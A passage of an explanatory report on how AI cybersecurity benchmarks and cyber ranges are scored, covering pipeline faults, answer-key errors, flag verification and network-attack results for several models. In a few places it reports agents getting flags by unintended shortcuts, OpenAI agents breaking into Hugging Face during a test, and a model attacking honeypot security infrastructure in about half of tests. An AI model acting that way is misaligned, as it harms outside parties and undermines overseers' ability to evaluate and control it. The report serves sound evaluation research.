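5. Aggregation: the method of combining the marks into one figure.

Each stage works on the output of the one before, so the score depends on all five:

score = aggregate(extract(generate(model, prompt(data))))

The eight benchmarks contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. Some tasks are multiple-choice, and in others the model rates the severity of a flaw or names the group behind an attack. The team tested ten models, four of them specialised in security. For each benchmark, they rebuilt the published pipeline as closely as they could. They then ran the same questions through a common pipeline, which kept the official answers but used consistent settings.

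Rebuilding the original benchmarks involved guesswork because the documentation left 36 of the 72 settings (nine for each of eight benchmarks) undefined and contradicted the released code on another eight. Two careful teams could therefore follow the same instructions and get different scores.

### How a capable model can score zero

Berriche and colleagues identified 15 kinds of fault, which they call failure modes. One of the largest affected RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its published settings use a line break as a stop sequence, a piece of text that makes the software cut off the model's output. This suits a model that replies with a single letter. Qwen3.6, however, works through a problem in writing before it answers:

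1. The model began its reasoning and started a new line.
2. The software detected the line break and stopped the model before it had given an answer.
3. The extraction step received an empty response and found no letter in it.
4. The scoring step marked the question wrong.

Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five parts of the benchmark. The team then removed the stop sequence so the model could finish writing, raised the maximum length from 100 tokens to 2,048, and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer. Its score rose to 85.9%. This gain reflects all three changes combined. Removing the stop sequence alone might not have been enough, because 100 tokens may have been too few for the model to finish its reasoning.

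Turning reasoning off probably did little harm when the benchmark was new. *RedSage* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, disabled reasoning in models where it was optional, and the older Qwen3-32B scored 85.4%.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on another benchmark, SecEval, without answering any questions. SecEval limits responses to five tokens, but the server that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The pipeline searched these messages for the letters A to D and counted the few that happened to match the right answers as correct. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

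Even when a model answers clearly, its score depends on how the pipeline looks for the answer. The security model Primus-Merged often gave the right letter on RedSage-Bench and then kept writing. It scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The benchmark's code calculates both scores and doesn't specify which one counts. The problem also occurred on a general, non-security test in *Auditing the Audit* (2026), where the pipeline could extract only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong.

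Testers also have to decide what to do with answers they cannot read. In one CTI-Bench task, a model reads a description of a known flaw and names its type in the CWE catalogue. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right:

correct answers / readable answers = 2/2 = 100%

correct answers / all questions = 2/1,000 = 0.2%

The published pipeline used the first formula. The second represents the failures more accurately, but neither measures Gemma-4's knowledge well, since the model scored 70.9% under the common pipeline.

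Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks sets out to test whether a model can follow a format. They considered the argument that following a format is part of the job, because a company's software may need an answer it can read automatically. A low formatting score would be useful to such a company if it were reported separately from the score for security knowledge.

### Rankings under a common pipeline

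The common pipeline raised the average score on every benchmark, as the table shows. Its last column gives the rank correlation between the ten models' order before and after, where −1 would mean the order had reversed.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score, original | Average score, common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 100 | 69% | 83% | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 39% | 71% | 0.03 |
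| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 48% | 58% | 0.42 |
| SecBench | 661 | 60% | 82% | 0.50 |
| CTI-Bench | 4,610 | 46% | 47% | 0.64 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | 73% | 88% | 0.65 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 75% | 85% | 0.71 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 59% | 92% | 0.73 |

Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. That is fairly easy to do, because there were eight benchmarks and one model's rise pushes others down. Models moved three places or more in 35 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark.

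These differences between pipelines could mislead someone choosing a security model. On MMLU-CS, the computer security part of a general exam, specialised models took the first three places under the original pipeline, but the best of them came sixth under the common one. Gemma-4, a general model, rose from eighth place to second.

The count of nine also leaves out two of the worst faults. Berriche and colleagues list GPT-5.4 as the exception and report that its rank on SecEval did not change. But its original score of 0.3% was the lowest of the ten models, and its score under the common pipeline was the highest. The published ranks make sense only if the original ranking used the repaired score of 81.4%. With the 0.3% that the published pipeline produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen nine places, and all ten models would have met the condition. The RedSage-Bench ranking also uses Qwen3.6's repaired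 score, which reduces the model's rise from seven places to one.

The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the large moves in rank. The team drew 5,000 random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the rankings each time. Every move of at least three places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. This resampling doesn't measure variation between runs, because each model's score came from a single run. Models with neighbouring ranks were often too close to separate. On SecBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%, each with a margin of error of more than two points.

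The common pipeline is not the only correct one, because there are reasonable alternatives to its settings for extracting answers, handling unreadable answers and giving partial credit. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that the rankings depend on the pipeline than that the new ranking is right.

### Similar scores, different rankings

Berriche and colleagues also compared the 23 tasks with one another using principal component analysis, which looks for the single pattern that accounts for the most variance in a table of scores. One pattern explained 95.25% of the variance. Yet within each of two pairs of almost identical tasks, the models ranked very differently on one task than on the other, with rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24.

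The team interprets the 95.25% as a sign that most tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way. But the calculation seems to measure how each model's scores rise and fall from task to task. The table had a row for each task and a column for each model, and the team standardised each column by subtracting the model's average score from each of its scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the averages removes the information about which models are better overall.

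The 95.25% therefore mainly shows that the same tasks are easy or hard for every model. If all pairs of models had the same correlation r across tasks, the share of variance that the pattern explains would be

(1 + 9r) / 10

and 95.25% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.95. The scores fit this reading. Under the common pipeline, no model scored above 8.3% at extracting attack techniques from CTI-Bench's reports, and none scored below 80% on the skills questions in RedSage-Bench. GPT-5.4 beat Gemma-4 on the skills questions, 93.2% to 91.4%, and lost to it on the extraction task, 5.0% to 8.3%. The two models' scores rose and fell together while their order reversed.

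The figures of 0.29 and 0.24 use Kendall's measure of rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of models:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten models make 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.29 means that 29 pairs ranked in the same order on both tasks and 16 ranked in opposite orders. For a correlation of 0.24, the counts are 28 and 17.

The first of these comparisons is between the CTI-Bench and AthenaBench tests in which models rate how severe a vulnerability is. CTI-Bench reports the average error, where lower is better, and AthenaBench converts the average error into a percentage, where higher is better. This conversion cannot change the order of the models, so other differences must explain why the two tests rank them differently. The tests use different questions, and their original pipelines extract answers differently.

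The second comparison is between two tests of whether a model can name the group behind an attack. The scoring rules clearly affect the results. CTI-Bench can give credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. Llama-3.3 scored 70% on CTI-Bench with that credit, 44% without it, and 0% on AthenaBench. Chance may also affect the results, because the tests have only 50 and 100 questions. With 50 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

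These three findings can all be true. The models' scores follow a common pattern because some tasks are much harder than others. Their ranking is less stable because it depends on smaller differences between models within each task. Changing the pipeline can move a few models' scores by dozens of points, which is enough to change the other models' ranks.

### Errors in the answer key

Official answers can be wrong as well. One RedSage-Bench question is about the total length of a network packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the official answer is 60.

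To find such errors, Berriche and colleagues flagged a question whenever at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and it differed from the official one. They flagged 1,140 questions, 89% of them from AthenaBench and SecEval. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against sources such as vulnerability databases and technical standards. In 238 cases (23.8%), the official answer was wrong and the models' shared answer was right. In 653 cases the official answer was right, so the models that agreed had made the same mistake. Both answers were wrong in 16 cases, and the other 91 remained uncertain. Human reviewers confirmed 46 of 50 sampled GPT-5.4 decisions.

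Of the flagged labels that were checked, 23.8% were wrong. This is not the benchmarks' overall error rate, because the team checked only questions where models disagreed with the official answer, which is where errors are most likely. The confirmed errors amount to about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, but nobody checked the rest.

In a similar search of seven general benchmarks, Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. If 3% of the unflagged security questions also had bad labels, that would be about 1,400 questions, far more than the audit confirmed.

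Faulty tasks especially distort measures of reliability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer-service test. Thirteen models succeeded in all five attempts on an average of 20.8% of the tasks, or 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. Both figures amount to about ten tasks, so the models had almost never succeeded consistently on the faulty ones.

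### Tracing a flag back to an attack

A capture-the-flag challenge avoids many of these problems because the grading software only has to check whether the submitted flag matches the correct one. But a match does not show how the model obtained the flag, and agents sometimes reach answers by unintended routes.

Milner and colleagues built a system called CTF-ABACUS to check whether each flag followed an attack. They used it on 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four public sets, about one attempt by each model at each challenge. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All six used the same scaffold, with a spending limit of $3 per attempt.

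The system first arranges everything the agent did into a single sequence of steps, each made up of an action, such as a command, and its output. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then separately label each step with its phase in a standard model of penetration testing. The phases run from gathering information to finding a weakness, exploiting it and acting on the access gained.

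Next, the system determines where the flag first appeared directly from the run's record. It also has an AI judge identify the first step that actually exploited the target, if there was one. A flag counts as following a demonstrated attack only if it came from the target after that step.

The CTF-ABACUS judges had no official solutions to compare with, so they could tell whether a model attacked the target before it got the flag, but not whether it used the weakness the challenge's designer intended. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark for writing exploits, is stricter. An agent succeeds only if it captures the flag and an AI judge, given the description of the flaw, confirms that the agent exploited that flaw.

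A flag may also lack a demonstrated attack because, in some puzzles, a model can legitimately work out the flag by reasoning alone. Human reviewers checked all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and concluded that the model had derived 115 of them.

### What the flags were worth

The models recovered 1,056 flags. Using Claude's labels, Milner and colleagues found that 72.9% were supported by a demonstrated attack and 10.9% by a confirmed derivation. The other 171 flags (16.2%) had neither. Contamination accounts for at most 17 of these, so replacing old challenges with new ones would not by itself eliminate unsupported flags.

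The share of flags with a demonstrated attack ranged from 62% to 87% across the four sets. The table gives the median of the six models for each set.

| Challenge set | Attempts that recovered a flag | Flags with a demonstrated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Cybench was the hardest set and also had the lowest share of flags with a demonstrated attack, so difficulty does not guarantee that a model got a flag through an attack. Both results may depend on the setup. In *Beyond Success Rate*, which used a different scaffold and more lenient rules, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved most of Cybench, and the share of their flags that followed an attack could also differ.

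Counting only flags with a demonstrated attack lowered the six models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the models recovered flags in roughly three-quarters of their attempts, and losing 27.1% of those flags would lower the average score by about 20 points.

The rank correlation between the original and the verified scores was 0.60 overall, ranging from −0.06 on the Hack The Box challenges to 0.88 on Cybench. Every model's overall score fell by a similar amount. The largest and smallest losses differ by 5.2 points, so two models could swap places only if their original scores were within about five points of each other. With one attempt per challenge, chance alone could produce gaps of that size.

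Milner and colleagues found that whether a flag lost its credit depended more on the challenge set than on the model. The challenge set explained 3.7% of the variation between runs, while the model explained 0.2%, less than chance alone would produce. Scores fell by 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. The scores would therefore mislead a buyer comparing models on one set less than a policymaker who took them as a measure of attacking skill.

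The same challenge could give different kinds of evidence for different models. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 of the 240 challenges. In 46.4% of these, a demonstrated attack preceded every recovered flag, and in 13.3% it preceded none. In the other 40.3%, it preceded some recovered flags but not others, so removing a few bad challenges would not solve the problem.

Milner and colleagues also looked for a quicker test than reading the whole record. A search for telltale keywords in the command that produced the flag marked as suspicious 28.2% of flags with a demonstrated attack and 29.0% of unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. The best single feature of a run did only slightly better than guessing, but the order of events distinguished the two groups.

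### Whether the route matters

Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to this kind of audit, which they call the "a win is a win" principle. A real attacker doesn't have to use the intended method, and a model that finds an easier way in may be showing the skill that defenders should worry about. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict what a model will do elsewhere, so a success counts for little if a small change in the test environment would have prevented it.

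Both arguments have some merit, and which one applies depends on where the easier way came from. Exploiting a weakness that a real system could also have is evidence of skill, but exploiting one that exists only because of how someone built the test is weak evidence that a model can attack real systems. CTF-ABACUS does not separate these cases.

The absence of an attack in a run doesn't prove that the model was unable to carry one out. If a flag is easy to get, even a very capable model can get it without an attack. The verified score measures how often models demonstrated an attack, and their true ability could be higher.

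Pass-or-fail scoring can hide skill in failed runs too. Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, reports on a study by Tarun Koyalwar, who had models attack 54 web applications without seeing the source code. Standard scoring recorded some successes that did not show the intended skill. But in many failed runs, the model had identified the right flaw and then made a small mistake, such as sending a badly formed request.

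### How reliable the AI judges are

AI models did most of the reading in both audits, so the conclusions depend on how well those models judge. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, GPT-5.4 had the fairly simple job of finding the answer in each response and comparing it with the official one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated this on most of the responses and reached the same verdict 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, but its score was only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself. People agreed with its verdicts on all 80 responses in a random sample and on 113 of 120 difficult ones.

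Deciding whether an agent has carried out an attack is harder. Security researchers judged 92 cases without first seeing the CTF-ABACUS verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place, and with 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag came from the target without an attack. If the same rates applied to all the flags, the two kinds of error would partly cancel out, and the share with a demonstrated attack would fall from 73% to about 70%. The sample is small, though, and Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges even a person can't always tell an attack from a shortcut.

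A second AI judge doesn't catch every error, because two models can make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether agents had taken shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also judged 25 cases, most of them difficult, and each model matched the human verdict in 19. The two models agreed with each other in 23 cases, but their shared verdict was wrong in 5 of those 23.

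An AI judge can be consistent without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes one that gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a run twice, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark may be wrong in some of those disagreements, but repeating the judgment could not show which ones.

AI judges have particular trouble with long records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared them with human reviewers on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges did well on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had interfered with its environment. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action from start to finish. CTF-ABACUS reduces this difficulty by dividing the record into labelled steps, but its central question still depends on the order of events across the whole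 run.

People can't read every record, and if something happens in 1% of runs, a sample of 92 runs has a 40% chance of missing it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, warns that spot checks may not be enough and recommends AI tools to help reviewers. Those tools need checking again when the models being tested change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rate can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. The agreement that Milner and colleagues measured for these six models may therefore not apply to later models.

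## Tests on new vulnerabilities and simulated networks

Testers can make it less likely that a model already knows the answers by using recently disclosed flaws, current software with no planted weaknesses, or private networks built for the test. Results on such tests in 2026 still varied widely. GPT-6 Astra's scores for writing exploits ranged from 39% to 100%, depending on the benchmark. On AISI's hardest simulated network, Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while its predecessor had never succeeded.

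### Old flaws and recent ones

On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI then built an internal version from more recently disclosed flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). This version covers June to August 2026 and contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol scored 5.5%.

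Sol's low score is partly due to a limit on run length. The benchmark stops a model after 300 turns, and OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of that limit. Sol scored about twice as high, 11.5%, at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts per flaw. Since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the scores must either average several attempts or include partial credit. If each attempt either passes or fails, the smallest number that fits all the published scores is ten attempts per flaw. With ten attempts per flaw, Astra would have succeeded in 78 of 200 attempts, and Sol in 11, or 23 with fewer limits. The company also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which tends to favour lucky results.

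Contamination can account for no more than the drop in score between the two versions, which is 61 percentage points for Astra and 67 for Sol, using the 11.5% figure. Its share of the drop is unknown because the versions differ in other ways. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full exploit under the test's rules. If only 15 do, the highest possible score is 75%, and 25 points of Astra's drop are not due to contamination. The scoring may also differ. The newer score measures how often the model ran code of its choice on the target, but the launch post doesn't explain what earns credit on the original.

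Testing a model trained before either set of flaws became public could help separate these causes. Its training data could not have included the answers to either set, so any gap between its two scores would have to come from difficulty, scoring or chance. OpenAI reports no such test.

Memory doesn't explain all of Astra's results on the newer version, because it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Its lead over Sol on the recent flaws is also hard to attribute to memory, unless its training data ran into the summer of 2026. But 20 flaws in one program are a small sample. If Astra could exploit some of them every time and the others never, the standard error from the choice of flaws alone would be about 11 points.

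ExploitGym, another benchmark for writing exploits, shows that a test can be hard even when its flaws are old.

| Test | Flaws | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Older | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Older | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Recent | 39.0% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

Astra did almost as badly on ExploitGym as on the recent flaws, so a low score on new flaws is not by itself evidence that a high score on old ones came from memory. OpenAI removed ExploitGym's six-hour time limit for both models, but says this made little difference because they work quickly. The best Claude result, 30.4%, was almost the same as Sol's.

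ExploitGym is also the test OpenAI agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later turned ExploitGym's hardest tasks into honeypots, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests according to OpenAI's post of 1 September and in 48% according to the launch post, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

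The company tested Astra without its production safeguards, and the released version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, so none of these exploit scores reflects what ordinary users could do with the model at launch.

### Current software with no planted flaw

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. For each challenge, the testers set a goal they can verify, but they don't plant a flaw or prepare a route to the goal. The model may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

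| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels predicted the results poorly. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. Chance could explain Astra's result, because a nine-point gap would be only slightly larger than its standard error if each level had about 65 challenges. Sol's flat results are harder to explain by chance, because a real difference in difficulty should have lowered its score between Easy and Hard.

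Difficulty may be hard to predict on real software. Testers who plant a flaw know what a solution requires, but on FrontierCyber they have to guess whether a usable flaw exists and how well hidden it is. A single careless mistake may make a product with a strong reputation easier to attack than one with a weak reputation.

The zero on Elite challenges also provides limited information. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes at a rate of 14% to 17% imply nearly 200 challenges below the Elite level, which leaves at most about 30 Elite challenges. A model that failed all 30 could still have a true success rate of up to 11%.

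Irregular and OpenAI give different accounts of how Astra does against the best-protected targets. Irregular concludes that Astra was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. Astra did exploit a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, the layer that separates web content from the rest of the computer. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The two sets of tests used different targets and procedures, so both accounts may be accurate. Expert guidance may also have helped Astra in OpenAI's tests, but the company doesn't describe how much the experts contributed.

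Results still varied between runs and between skills on Irregular's other two test suites. One of them, CyScenarioBench, has ten long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and Astra solved nine of the scenarios at least once. It succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at those nine, so its results on the same scenario often changed between runs.

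The Atomic Challenges suite has 22 shorter tasks in three areas. Astra succeeded in every attempt at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol succeeded in 94% and 85% of attempts respectively. On evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed, the two were nearly equal, with Astra at 52% and Sol at 51%. Astra failed every attempt at two of the 22 tasks. Both must be evasion tasks, because it had perfect scores in the other two areas, so its average on the remaining evasion tasks was higher than 52%.

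An average over the three areas would have shown Astra improving but hidden its lack of progress in evasion, which matters most when someone is monitoring the network.

### Ten runs on a simulated network

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over completely. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI reports that the model averaged 22 steps per run. The three successful runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's failed runs therefore got only slightly further on average than Opus's runs, although the two models' success rates look very different.

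AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower is a range based on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first checkpoint had never completed it, but that checkpoint got stuck in the part of the network that resembles an ordinary office, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

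The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a success rate from a small number of runs. For an observed rate p from n runs, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the usual formula, it still gives a sensible range when every run succeeds or every run fails. For n successes in n runs, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). The table applies the formula to AISI's results, including those on its newest range, Zero Energy.

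| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

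These intervals are slightly narrower than exact ones, because the exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for any true rate, while the Wilson method's coverage averages close to 95%.

The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and shared nine successes in 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would happen 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower for the first time, which adds to the evidence. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what the best models can do. A published score therefore applies to one version of a model, and the model's name may not identify which version.

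Progress on short security tasks doesn't always carry over to simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with closed ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on a simulated network called The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network.

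GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. A test that ended at step 7 would have made it seem the most efficient attacker. AISI notes that the number of steps alone can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks a security skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research networks have separate systems for user accounts. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no route planted for models to find, and the models received only the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems.

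AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) recounts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

Luck does not plausibly explain the gap between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and the two models were equally good, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had all 12 successes only one time in 455. However, according to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

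OpenAI's models went from always failing on this network to always succeeding in about two months, between the releases of Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. For a single run, the standard error is 46 points at a success rate of 30% and zero at 0% or 100%. A wide spread between runs, such as Mythos Preview's on The Last Ones, may therefore last only while a task is near the limit of what models can do.

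Twelve successes do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, because the interval includes true success rates as low as 76%. Raising the lower limit to 95% would take 73 successes in a row, which would cost about $12,000 at the median cost per run. Raising it to 99% would take about 380.

### Time and cost when every run succeeds

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra have the same success rate on Zero Energy but differ in speed and cost. The medians are from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), and the fastest run is from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

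| Runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | $50 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took almost three times as long as its fastest and cost more than three times as much, so headlines about a five-hour attack describe one unusually quick run. AISI spent five months building the range, and Thesis9 notes that some coverage compared this with the five hours the model took to complete it.

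The perfect success rates depend on how long AISI let the models work. If it had stopped every run after 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, only about half of that model's runs would have succeeded. Most or all of GPT-6 Astra's runs would probably have failed, since its median was 42.6 hours. The results would then have shown a large spread between attempts and a large gap between the two models.

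GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same result on this network for an attacker who can wait two days. The remaining difference could still affect whether defenders notice the attack in time, but a range without defenders can't measure that.

### How Zero Energy differed from a real network

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary users could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's public release has tighter limits, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI does extra vetting before giving anyone broader access.

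Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack, so a model could trigger alerts without losing its access. Astra failed about half of its attempts at Irregular's evasion tasks, which suggests that the lack of a response matters. AISI's experiment doesn't show whether an Astra model would do much worse on Zero Energy if someone were watching, or would change its approach and still succeed.

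A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they could reach internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines, like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. According to Thesis9, the next version of the range will test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold.

The error weakens the claim that the models broke into the company from outside, but it doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded where Sol failed, since all three were tested on the same range. The test still shows that the Astra models could move from a foothold to control of the research systems without a planted route or human help.

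Zorz lists several other differences from real networks. AISI turned off some Windows security features that protect login details, because they didn't work well in its simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, which most organisations rely on for logins and security tools. A smaller network is easier to explore but offers fewer ways in, so its size could have helped or hindered the models.

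AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human partner could improve them. This is reasonable for the network AISI built, but the results don't set a floor for a defended network, because defences could lower the success rate by an unknown amount.

All 23 successful runs were also on one network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 59% of its attempts across ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which is some reason for caution about expecting similar results on other networks.

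### How token budgets change the result

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write in one run. If a model reaches the limit, the run counts as a failure, even if the model was making progress. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* draws on runs with up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 capture-the-flag challenges and up to 100 million for The Last Ones.

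Raising the limit is not enough for long runs, because a model's context can hold only so much text. The researchers therefore had the model replace its earlier work with a summary whenever the text grew too long. They also let it keep submitting answers after a wrong one and told it when it had finished the task. Because such a run contains many attempts, its success rate is closer to the chance of succeeding within k attempts than to the chance of being right the first time. That suits a test of attacking, but it would overstate how well a model does defensive work without such feedback.

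Larger token budgets improved results on security tasks, and newer models generally gained the most from them. An old model and a new one may score about the same on a small budget because both run out of tokens, even though the newer one might score higher with a larger budget. The researchers recommend reporting success as a curve over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget.

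On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If its cost per token was about the same in every run, the fastest run used about 22 million. A limit of 10 million tokens, which is more than many benchmarks allow, would probably have reduced its success rate from 100% to zero.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that, in tests outside security, splitting a fixed budget between separate runs helped least on tasks in which a model changes its environment as it works. Attacking a network is that kind of task, because each step depends on access gained earlier. Ten runs of 10 million tokens on The Last Ones would therefore probably achieve less than one run of 100 million, although the researchers did not test this.

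The number of runs behind such curves also varies by model. For The Last Ones, AISI has ten runs of up to 100 million tokens for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.5 and several other older models, it has five runs beyond 10 million tokens. Part of the difference between old and new models at large token budgets could therefore come from the small number of runs.

Token prices vary widely between models. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek sometimes succeeded, but not if it always stalled at the same step. Comparing models at equal cost could therefore change the ranking on easy tasks, where cheap models sometimes succeed, but make little difference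 on hard ones.

### Time horizons

AISI also uses its shorter tests to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

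Plotting time horizons by release date shows how quickly the best models are improving. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t/d)

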